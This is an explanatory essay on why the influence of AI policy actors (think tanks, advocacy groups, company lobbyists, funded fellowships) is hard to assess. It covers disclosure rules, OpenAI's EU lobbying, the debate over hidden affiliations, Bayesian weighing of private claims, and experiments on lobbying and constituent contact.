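# Why the track record of AI policy actors is hard to judge

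## What would a track record in AI policy consist of?

AI policy is the laws, official rules and company practices that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. An AI policy actor is a person or organisation that tries to change what governments or AI companies do about AI, whether the aim is stricter rules or lighter ones. An actor's track record would be evidence of how much difference its past work made, solid enough to rely on when deciding whether to fund, join or listen to the actor. There is plenty of evidence about what these actors do, but much less about what effect it had.

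### The actors and how they work

Think tanks supply analysis. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, for example, advises governments on AI and other technologies. Advocacy groups press for particular measures. ControlAI, for example, briefs British members of parliament on the dangers of advanced AI. Fellowship programmes such as Horizon help people with relevant knowledge get government posts. Funders support many of these organisations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder of AI safety and governance work and has made grants to CSET.

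Companies are policy actors too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a policy team and hires lobbyists. It spent $2.11 million on US federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia spent about the same. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

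Campaign committees raise money to help or defeat candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News's *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

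AI policy actors do both outsider work, which is public campaigning through the press, statements and elections, and insider work, which is private advice to decision makers. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has done both and compared them in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders are fairly free to say what they believe, including about extinction, and bet that policymakers will see the message in the media they read. Insiders talk directly to whoever currently handles AI in an administration, try to be useful to that person, choose their words carefully and settle for small improvements.

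Charbel admits that these are caricatures. An employee of a government AI safety institute is about as far inside as anyone can get, but a ControlAI briefing is harder to place, because the group talks directly to a legislator and then makes the conversation fairly public. Both sides of the argument also use both ways of working. Anthropic does both at once, by employing lobbyists in Washington and spending money on elections.

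### From activity to impact

Each actor has a theory of change, an account of how it expects its work to achieve its goal. As Charbel reconstructs it, ControlAI's theory is that briefing enough members of parliament and building public pressure will force the government to act. Charbel doubts that this would work in France, where two or three people in the executive matter more for AI than the whole parliament. CeSIA therefore focuses on ministers' advisers there. Both theories could be right for their own countries.

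The two plans follow the same basic steps. Activity leads to access, access to influence, influence to a policy, and the policy to an impact. Cases with evidence for every step are rare. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a funder's account from the Open Philanthropy years, opens with one such case from outside AI.

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote a report on control of the arsenal for a proliferation task force funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where they presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. He and Lugar introduced a bill that Carter helped draft, and the resulting programme paid former Soviet states to decommission their stockpiles.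 By 2013 it had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

The first link, activity, is the easiest to observe because an evaluator only needs to know what the actor did and what it spent. But Nvidia reports its lobbying costs under a tax-code rule while Anthropic and OpenAI follow the lobbying law, so Infobae warned that their totals are not exactly comparable. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also cautions that a declared expense does not show that any public decision changed.

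Access is the ability to get a decision maker's time and attention. An evaluator would want to know whether a meeting took place, who attended, and preferably whether the official read the memo or called back with a question. Access can be checked, at least in principle, because a meeting has a date and a list of attendees. Some of this information becomes public. For example, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

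Influence is where the trouble starts. It is a change in what a decision maker does that would not have happened without the actor. What would have happened if the actor had not acted is the counterfactual, and influence is the gap between the two:

influence = (what the decision maker did) − (what the decision maker would have done without the actor)

The minus sign is figurative, since decisions are rarely numbers, but the formula shows that measuring influence takes two observations, and only the first is ever available. The nuclear case has the same problem. Muehlhauser's notes cite a later book by Carter and William Perry, which recounts that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Without the report, there might have been much the same bill, or a weaker one, or one that came too late. Nunn's testimony suggests that the report had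 some effect, but it does not settle how much of the programme to credit to the report.

*The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) defines influence as control over political outcomes, setting aside conceptions of power as control over resources or over actors. On this approach, an actor is powerful if it manages to move outcomes closer to what it wants. Outcomes are public, so researchers can observe them. But researchers still have to work out what would have happened without the group, because an outcome can move towards a group's wishes for other reasons.

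Actors can also influence policy by preventing new rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies' lobbying had been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support, as PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reported. If such lobbying works, there is no new law to examine, and an evaluator would have to show that officials would otherwise have acted.

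The next link, policy, is more visible. Dür and De Bièvre point out that a political outcome can be either the official position that public authorities take or the way they carry it out, and the two can differ. The European Union's AI Act is law, but Charbel expects its success to depend on how the EU's AI Office implements it and whether the Commission is willing to issue fines. So an evaluator needs the text of the policy and, later, evidence of enforcement.

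Impact is the difference that the changed decision makes to the outcome the actor cares about, so estimating it requires a second counterfactual. For the nuclear programme, one would subtract the warheads that the successor states would have dismantled anyway. The remaining number is still only a proxy, because the purpose was to keep bombs away from terrorists and hostile states, and nobody can count the thefts that did not occur. Impact is even harder to judge for a funder like Muehlhauser's, which is concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. When he wrote, the outcome that would show whether its grants had been worth making was still in the future.

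Actors measure whichever link in the chain they can see. Charbel reports that outsiders generally track press mentions and the number of people they reach, which are near the activity end of the chain. One of Charbel's own main measures is how often official documents that will change an administration's AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. This measure is much further along the chain, but it doesn't show what would have happened without CeSIA. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has objected that officials pick up language that was already politically acceptable, so a high count may show that advocates adapted to the political climate rather than changed it. Charbel takes the objection seriously, and a citation count alone probably cannot answer it.

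### How a forecaster's record differs

There is a neighbouring field in which people do keep score. A forecaster states a probability that something will happen, then it happens or it doesn't, and anyone who has both facts can work out how far off the forecast was. The standard measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

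Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a bill a 0.8 chance of passing, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

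The rule also penalizes overconfidence. A forecaster who gives each of ten bills a 0.8 chance of passing, and sees eight pass, averages 0.16. One who declares all ten certain to pass averages a worse 0.20. Over many questions, forecasters score best by stating what they actually believe, an incentive that advocacy groups don't have when they write their annual reports.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, said in a master class published by Edge (2015) that forecasting tournaments had made it possible to "keep score" on messy real-world events. He also thought they had at least two-thirds of the way to go before they could guide policy with precision.

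Evaluators can score a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with what happened. To score a policy actor, they would need to know what would have happened if the actor had done nothing, which no one can observe. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around the same problem in a forecasting test for AI models by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, instead of the real world. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing (for example, a civilisation becomes a republic or gains 500 gold), play the altered copy forward and score the forecasts against what happens in it.

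IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, did something similar with people. Its FOCUS programme was meant to help analysts work out how events would have gone if somebody had acted differently at a given moment, which is roughly the question a policy track record has to answer. Because nobody can re-run history, IARPA tested its methods by having hundreds of people make predictions inside complex simulations. The effect of Carter's report can't be tested this way, because there is no simulation of the US Senate in November 1991 that could be run again without it.

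A track record also needs enough cases to separate skill from luck. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions, so luck roughly averages out. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with poker, where players reduce the role of luck by playing many hands, and notes that humanity lives through the arrival of powerful AI only once. An organisation that works for years on two or three bills also has too few results for luck to average out.

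The contrast makes forecasters look a little better than they are, because their skill fades the further ahead they predict. According to the same post, even the best forecasters drift towards chance a few years out. In the Freeciv test, the average score of nine AI models worsened from 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 on questions 210 turns ahead, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Still, one can at least measure this decline in forecasters.

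Some claims of influence are still better supported than others. Courts and historians use documents, timing and testimony to judge what caused a single event, and an evaluator of policy work can do the same. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing about advocacy in general in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call such evaluation a craft that depends on trained judgment. It produces an argument that other people can dispute rather than a score.

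### Who needs the judgement

Donors have to decide whether to renew a grant or send the money elsewhere. Teles and Schmitt write that influence "is what funders are really paying for", so donors need to know how much influence and impact a grant produces per dollar, and these are the two links that are hardest to observe.

Job seekers are deciding where to spend years of their lives. Charbel urges readers to consider jobs inside their own administrations, and mentions that programmes such as Horizon and Talos have placed a few people in very relevant institutions. Someone weighing that advice against an offer from a think tank wants to know how much one more person would add to the think tank's work, and even an accurate history of the think tank might not show that.

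Officials deciding whose memo to read and whose call to return mostly need to know whether a group's facts held up last time and whether it was open about whom it speaks for. The group's past influence on other officials matters less to them, and might even be a reason for caution.

The public has a different stake in these track records. Dür and De Bièvre argue that how we judge the place of interest groups in a democracy depends on how much power they have and how evenly it is spread, since groups that constantly win may undermine the legitimacy of elected government. Public First says it put more than $63 million into the 2026 American midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Both camps claimed success afterwards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but voters cannot tell from those claims what effect the spending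 had.

Track records in AI policy are hard to judge for several reasons. Much of the work happens in private. Actors build relationships that may be useful later, and results can take many years to appear. Some funders practise hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. Public tallies such as bills passed and elections won can mislead. Several groups often push for the same change, so each can claim credit for it, and people may still disagree about whether the change did good or harm.

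## How much of the work can an outsider see?

An outsider may not know what advice an AI policy actor gave, whether the actor and an official were in contact, what the actor wants and which network it belongs to, or who pays for its work. Some of these facts may be public while others are private. A company's lobbyists usually disclose their spending but keep their advice private. A think tank may publish all its advice while few of its readers know who funds it. A public website may list a fellow's name and office, but nobody outside that office can tell what the fellow wrote.

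An evaluator who hasn't seen the advice can't compare what an actor asked for with what the official then did. If the contact itself is secret, the evaluator won't know there is anything to compare. Hidden motives make it hard to say what would count as success, because an actor's stated goal may not be its real one. Hidden money matters most to the officials who have to decide which memos to trust.

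### What the disclosure rules cover

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports listing the client, the lobbyists, the amount spent, the issues and bills, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, give the dates, or explain what they asked for. So the public can know that Anthropic's lobbyists contacted both chambers and the White House in the spring of 2026, but not what they wanted from any particular senator.

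The act also leaves out much of what AI policy actors do. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist. A written answer to an official's request for specific information also doesn't count as a lobbying contact, and answering such requests is a large part of a trusted adviser's work.

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU's institutions describe their goals, the legislation they track and roughly what they spend. Commissioners, their close advisers and the Commission's managers also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, giving the date, the organisation and a short subject line. Outsiders can therefore count meetings, which they can't do with the American reports.

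Meeting counts show that senior Commission officials have met industry about AI far more often than they have met civil society. The counts are a fair guide to who gets access to these officials. But they cover only the meetings that officials listed, so they leave out phone calls, emails and conversations with the junior staff who often draft the texts. The subject lines of the listed meetings also don't show what the visitors asked for.

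### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Freedom of information requests can sometimes fill that gap. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals and spoke repeatedly of the need for global AI regulation. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents about the draft AI Act that TIME magazine had obtained from the European Commission through such requests.

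The European Commission kept a record of a June 2022 meeting, the first between OpenAI's staff and Commission officials in Brussels. OpenAI's staff worried that the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose AI systems, such as GPT-3, as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. An anonymous Commission source told TIME that the staff did not openly ask for lighter rules for OpenAI or describe what good rules would look like.

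Three months later OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper that was far more specific. The company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. It recommended scrapping an amendment that would have put generative AI in the high-risk class if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions that a person would then check. An outsider who had only the record of the June meeting would have known OpenAI's concerns but not what it wanted officials to do.

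The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and placed a smaller set of duties on "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for."

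OpenAI responded that policymakers had asked it in September 2022 for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it had drawn on that experience in commenting on the draft AI Act. It added that the act had changed substantially since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

A match between a request and a result doesn't prove influence. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the act's burden on large AI providers, which could also explain the result. But without the paper, nobody outside could have noticed the match. Before June 2023, anyone who judged OpenAI's policy work by Altman's speeches would have missed that the company was also trying to narrow the most comprehensive AI law then in preparation.

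The documents came out after nine months, because a journalist requested them from an institution that had to answer. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so a reporter can't use it to get a similar paper from a Senate office.

### Advice with one reader

Much insider advice is even harder to trace. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, CeSIA co-founder Charbel-Raphael (2026) estimates that 70% of the group's work is private, consisting of memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. Charbel-Raphael describes CeSIA's website as a showcase meant to build its credentials, which doesn't necessarily reflect its staff's daily work, and also guesses that about 90% of policy work inside administrations is largely invisible, though no data support that number.

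The post opens with fourteen questions about who was behind developments in AI governance. Who convinced Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, of the risks of AI? Who got the provisions on general-purpose models into the AI Act? Who negotiated the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit? Charbel-Raphael has private information about some of these and guesses about others, but admits not knowing many of the answers, and later added that CeSIA was not in the room for the vast majority of these developments. If someone who does this work for a living often can't tell who did what, a donor outside the field is unlikely to be able to.

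One of CeSIA's own examples of such work involves a UNESCO working group's report on red lines for AI, meaning things that should never be allowed. The group's draft had red lines for how people use AI but none for how AI systems themselves behave, so it largely missed the danger of losing control of them. CeSIA objected and drafted the missing section, which went into the report. Once UNESCO publishes the report, anyone will be able to check that the section exists. To check who wrote it, or whether UNESCO would have added something similar anyway, they would need the earlier drafts and an account from somebody who was there.

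A reader who works in the same French circles replied that nothing pushes poor private work to improve, because nobody criticises it and its failures don't show or hurt the group's reputation. So few people in an executive branch matter for AI that one clumsy group could ruin everyone else's access to them without anybody noticing. The reader wanted insiders to be honest and open about what they believe and why, so that people trust them for being right, but did not ask them to do less insider work.

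Much of the post is about how to avoid annoying officials, so its author plainly takes the danger seriously. Earlier in the same exchange, Charbel-Raphael also pointed out that the few results credited to CeSIA by name were, or soon would be, open to public checking. The objection still mostly holds for donors and job seekers, who can't see whether a group follows its own advice. But it goes a little too far, because an official who gets a bad memo can stop replying. That is a correction of sorts, though only the group and the official find out.

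Charbel-Raphael warns funders of a "legibility bias", a preference for work they can see, which may leave private work underfunded. A donor who ignores every private claim will therefore pass over some good groups, but believing every claim would mean funding many meetings that changed nothing.

### Who pays the fellows

The dispute over Horizon's fellowship programme was about money and affiliation. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each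 had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

American law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, but critics were concerned about the funders' interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties, and called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Researchers who worked on present-day harms such as bias feared that the network would turn Congress's attention from these harms to remote catastrophes.

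Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, that its fellows held a range of views on those risks, and that it did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the funder was not actively involved in screening, training or placing fellows, and he denied that it or its grantees were after money. Both men pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

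The written evidence on motives fits either account. Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised to value ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, and a page on Open Philanthropy's site explained that fellows would help to draft legislation. "Covertly" is therefore too strong for much of what Fortune (2023) described when it summed up the Politico report as revealing an organisation that was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A reporter could piece the network together from such pages, documents and interviews, though a busy Senate aide probably would not have.

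Some of the money was harder to find. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife, donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some AI campaign groups don't have to name their donors.

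Even with complete accounts, an outsider wouldn't know what the fellows did. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, would not tell Bordelon whether the senator's Horizon fellow was helping with it. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some provisions on AI research. A list of placements would show all three as AI fellows in important offices.

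The same article describes an actor who deliberately kept the advice itself out of public view. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said this was because the proposal was not yet final. That is an ordinary reason, but keeping the proposal private also meant that dozens of staffers could consider it before anyone outside could criticise it.

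### The argument over hidden affiliations

Many people in this network belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and was early to take up the risk of human extinction from AI. They disagreed about how open to be. Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, accused people in AI safety of privately wanting to stop progress towards human-level AI while publicly backing milder measures to look reasonable and gain influence. They argued that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever your intentions. One commenter objected that this stretched the meaning of "lying", because someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if it has a better chance, as long as they don't deny wanting $20.

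The accusation prompted a longer discussion between habryka and OliviaJ, titled *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. Habryka helps run LessWrong, the forum where the discussion appeared. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, then moved to Washington, where she became more sympathetic to people who kept quiet.

One reason was that she had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction. The risk of extinction also takes a long time to explain, so in meetings she was tempted to mention it briefly and move on to something closer to the policy being discussed, such as terrorists misusing AI. Journalists could also be hostile, linking people to EA and its disgraced donor Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in a huge fraud, without mentioning that, in her view, no other community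 had thought as deeply about catastrophic AI risk.

Habryka accepted that extinction is hard to explain to a stranger, but he objected to people asking others to conceal their connections. He had heard from a number of EAs in Washington that people there were recruiting one another into important policy posts, asking each other to hide how well they knew one another, and punishing those who talked. This was hearsay, but OliviaJ had experienced something milder herself. A few people in AI governance, outside Washington, had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and that they wanted her to do the same.

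Habryka worried mainly about trust. He argued that once the public catches a group hiding its affiliations, people have no good way of knowing what else it is hiding and may turn on everyone connected with it. He feared something like the McCarthy era's hunt for communists. He thought FTX had made this worse, because Bankman-Fried had also been very successful at getting his way in Washington, and habryka could not tell Bankman-Fried's methods from those other EAs were using. The damage from this kind of secrecy is also hard to see, because the people who could report a problem have reasons to cover it up.

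A senator who had already mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI asked Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka cited this as an example of evasion, but plenty of well-informed people really don't know, and a listener can't tell an honest "I don't know" from a tactical one.

OliviaJ settled on a middle position, that people should answer honestly when asked about their affiliations and never ask others to play them down, but needn't bring the subject up. After the dialogue came out, one reader doubted that there was much trust to lose, because people in politics already assume that their opponents act in bad faith. Another repeated habryka's earlier answer that people in Washington forgive a politician who drops a promised policy but not someone who misrepresents whom they work with. A third proposed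 as a test that an official who later learned everything an adviser thinks should not be surprised.

The Politico articles gave a rough check on how much harm openness does. Both speakers were glad of them, and OliviaJ thought the exposure had so far hardly blocked anyone's work. That was one person's impression soon afterwards, so it is only weak evidence that disclosure would not be ruinous.

Habryka would have liked someone to publish a detailed account, with names, of what these people were doing in Washington. He didn't think he could write it himself because he had promised to keep too many secrets, and he expected that it would make him enemies. People who criticise secrecy can also have reasons for discretion. In *Integrity*, Habryka complained that Conjecture had pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would upset Conjecture's private dealings with the AI companies.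 OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story. The background note to *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, by Habryka and Gabriel Alfour (the Gabe of the post on lying), confirms that Alfour had asked for some comments to be deleted.

### What a private claim is worth

Funders can see more than the public can, because grantees will tell them things in confidence, but they often can't pass on what they learn. Open Philanthropy made 311 grants in 2019. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that it had completed one major case study of its own impact and had several shorter ones under way. He explained that these were internal, and that many were unsuitable for publication because they drew on frank conversations with grantees and others in the field.

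That reason is believable, since a grantee who expected to be quoted would be less frank, which would make the study worse. But outsiders learn only that a funder reviewed its own work and found some of it plausibly important. The funder had also picked cases where it already thought its money had made a difference, so even a reader with access to the files would not learn how often its grants achieve nothing. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy did not yet have a robust, repeatable way to investigate such cases, and that it was gaining clarity mainly about criminal justice and farm animal welfare, not AI.

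Suppose a group says it has had important successes that it can't discuss. How much that should change anyone's mind depends on how often an ineffective group would say the same thing. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

Say that 30% of groups like this one are effective. Nearly all groups claim private successes, so let 95% of the effective ones do it and 85% of the ineffective ones. Out of 1,000 groups, 300 are effective and 285 of those make the claim. The other 700 are ineffective, and 595 of them make it too. The chance that a group making the claim is effective is therefore:

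285 / (285 + 595) = 0.32

The claim raises the estimate from 30% to 32%. How impressive it sounds hardly matters, because ineffective groups make it too.

Now suppose instead that an official who dealt with the group confirms independently that its advice changed a decision. This is rarer, so say it happens for 40% of effective groups and 5% of ineffective ones, which makes 120 groups and 35 groups:

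120 / (120 + 35) = 0.77

The official's confirmation raises the estimate from the same 30% to 77%. It has a larger effect than the group's own claim because its likelihood ratio is higher. This ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the group is effective than if it isn't. It is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1, for the group's claim and 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, for the official's confirmation.

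The second result depends heavily on the assumption that officials would vouch for only 5% of ineffective groups. They may vouch for a group out of politeness, or to stay on good terms with one that has been useful to them. If they would vouch for 20% of ineffective groups, the same confirmation raises the estimate only to 46%. Praise is therefore better evidence when the official volunteered it, can point to a particular decision, and has nothing to gain by giving it. An evaluator who can question officials in confidence is more likely to find out whether these conditions hold.

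An official's silence is weak evidence that a group is ineffective. With the original numbers, 60% of effective groups get no confirmation from an official, and learning that a group has none lowers the estimated chance that it is effective from 30% to 21%.

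## Does access to officials change what they decide?

An evaluator who confirms that a group met the right legislators, and that they then voted the way the group wanted, still hasn't shown that the meetings affected the votes. Imagine a legislature of 100 members, 40 of whom already favour a bill. A lobbyist for the bill meets 30 of those 40, because they are easier to reach, and 5 of the other 60. Nobody changes their mind. Of the 35 members who had a meeting, 30 vote yes (86%), compared with 10 of the 65 who had none (15%). In an annual report, that difference would make the lobbying look very successful.

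The bias can also run the other way. Groups may concentrate on legislators whose support is in doubt and ignore the safe ones, as Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out about donors in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. Even if the effort works, the legislators a group concentrates on may still support it less often than the ones it ignored. De Figueiredo and Richter discuss this difficulty of separating cause from effect at length in their review of research on lobbying.

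One way to test whether access changes decisions is to choose at random which officials a group contacts. Political scientists have persuaded several campaign groups and working lobbyists to do this in American legislatures, but none of the experiments was about AI.

### What gets a group a meeting

CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, wanted more members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it asked 191 House offices, all of one party, for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The email to a random third of the offices called the attendees "local campaign donors", while the email to the rest called them "local constituents". Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment with CREDO, kept everything else in the request the same.

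The donor label hardly changed whether an office agreed to a meeting. Of the offices that read about donors, 48.4% agreed, compared with 43.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the label did change who attended. The representative or chief of staff was offered by 12.5% of the offices that read about donors and 2.4% of the others. Counting legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff as well raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. If the label made no difference, gaps this large would occur less than one time in a hundred.

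These percentages come from small numbers. About 64 offices got the donor email and 127 got the other one, so 12.5% is eight offices and 2.4% is three. The experiment is good evidence that the label helped, but how much it helped is uncertain.

Other studies have found less of an advantage for donors. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes two laboratory experiments by the political scientist Michelle Chin and colleagues, in which 69 and then 96 congressional staff chose whom to put in a mock diary. Constituents had a clear advantage, but people linked to a political action committee, which collects and gives out campaign money, did not. Staff may choose differently when they know a researcher is watching. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom of information requests to American municipalities and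 found no evidence that donors had better access. This result may not apply to meetings with representatives, because public bodies must by law answer such requests, while representatives don't have to meet anybody.

CREDO's better meetings made no visible difference to its bill. Nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, an equal share of each group, including several whose offices had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill. Kalla and Broockman therefore leave open whether access leads to influence, and the experiment could hardly have settled the question with only nine cosponsors.

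Access may still matter as a step toward something else. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign interests, treats access as having little value in itself but leading to more consequential stages, such as drafting a bill and amending it in committee. Both camps in the AI debate now spend heavily on American elections. Their money may well get them meetings with more senior officials, but CREDO's experience gives no grounds for concluding that those meetings change votes.

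### When voters write and call

Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, did measure votes in an experiment published in 2009. He worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to Magee, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition had its supporters email the legislators in one of them. He then compared the groups on two pivotal votes.

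The emails raised support by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each legislator got only about three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may not hear from many of them.

An estimate from 120 people is also rough. If there were 60 in each group and the votes split about evenly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about nine points:

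√(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.09

The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. Bergan's own calculation may have produced a narrower range, but no analysis of so few legislators can estimate the effect precisely.

Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill, on 148 legislators in Michigan. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, put the effect at 11 to 12 points, regardless of the legislator's party or gender or how competitive the district was. Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan had suggested in 2009 that phone campaigns might work better than email, in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). The Michigan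 effect was smaller than the effect in the earlier email test, but the two tests involved different bills in different states, so comparing them can't show which method works better.

Two positive results are more convincing than one, and both concern what legislators did. But three emails may not have the same effect in Congress, whose members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The second figure is the first scaled up by population and then doubled because Congress attracts more attention. This is a large extrapolation from two experiments that each covered one issue.

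Email may also influence legislators less than it did in 2009. Sending a message used to take more effort, so receiving many of them showed that people cared. Now a group can generate a mass of emails for little more than the cost of a few, as *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* explains, and legislators presumably know this.

### When lobbyists supply expertise

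Think tanks and insider groups mostly offer expert information. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether such information changes legislators' positions. They ran four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the North. They randomly chose which legislators got information about which bills.

| Lobbyist | Legislators | Information | Sign of support | Effect in points (standard error) |
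|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 81 | Face-to-face briefing | Cosponsoring | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | One-page report by email | Tweet | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Report by email and post | Tweet | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | 196 | Economic forecasts by email | Tweet | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the effects is statistically significant. Given the standard errors, it is also unlikely that the information in any of the first three experiments raised support by more than about three points. We can learn much less from the fourth, because no legislator in either group tweeted.

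The veterans' advocate was well placed to persuade legislators. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern with good relationships in the legislature, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. A nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, and support among them rose by an estimated 4.0 points. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust such staff more than lobbyists. The estimate is weak evidence for that on its own, because its standard error was 3.1 points. But Zelizer found a rise of about five points in an earlier experiment with the same staffer in the same legislature, which gives the idea some support.

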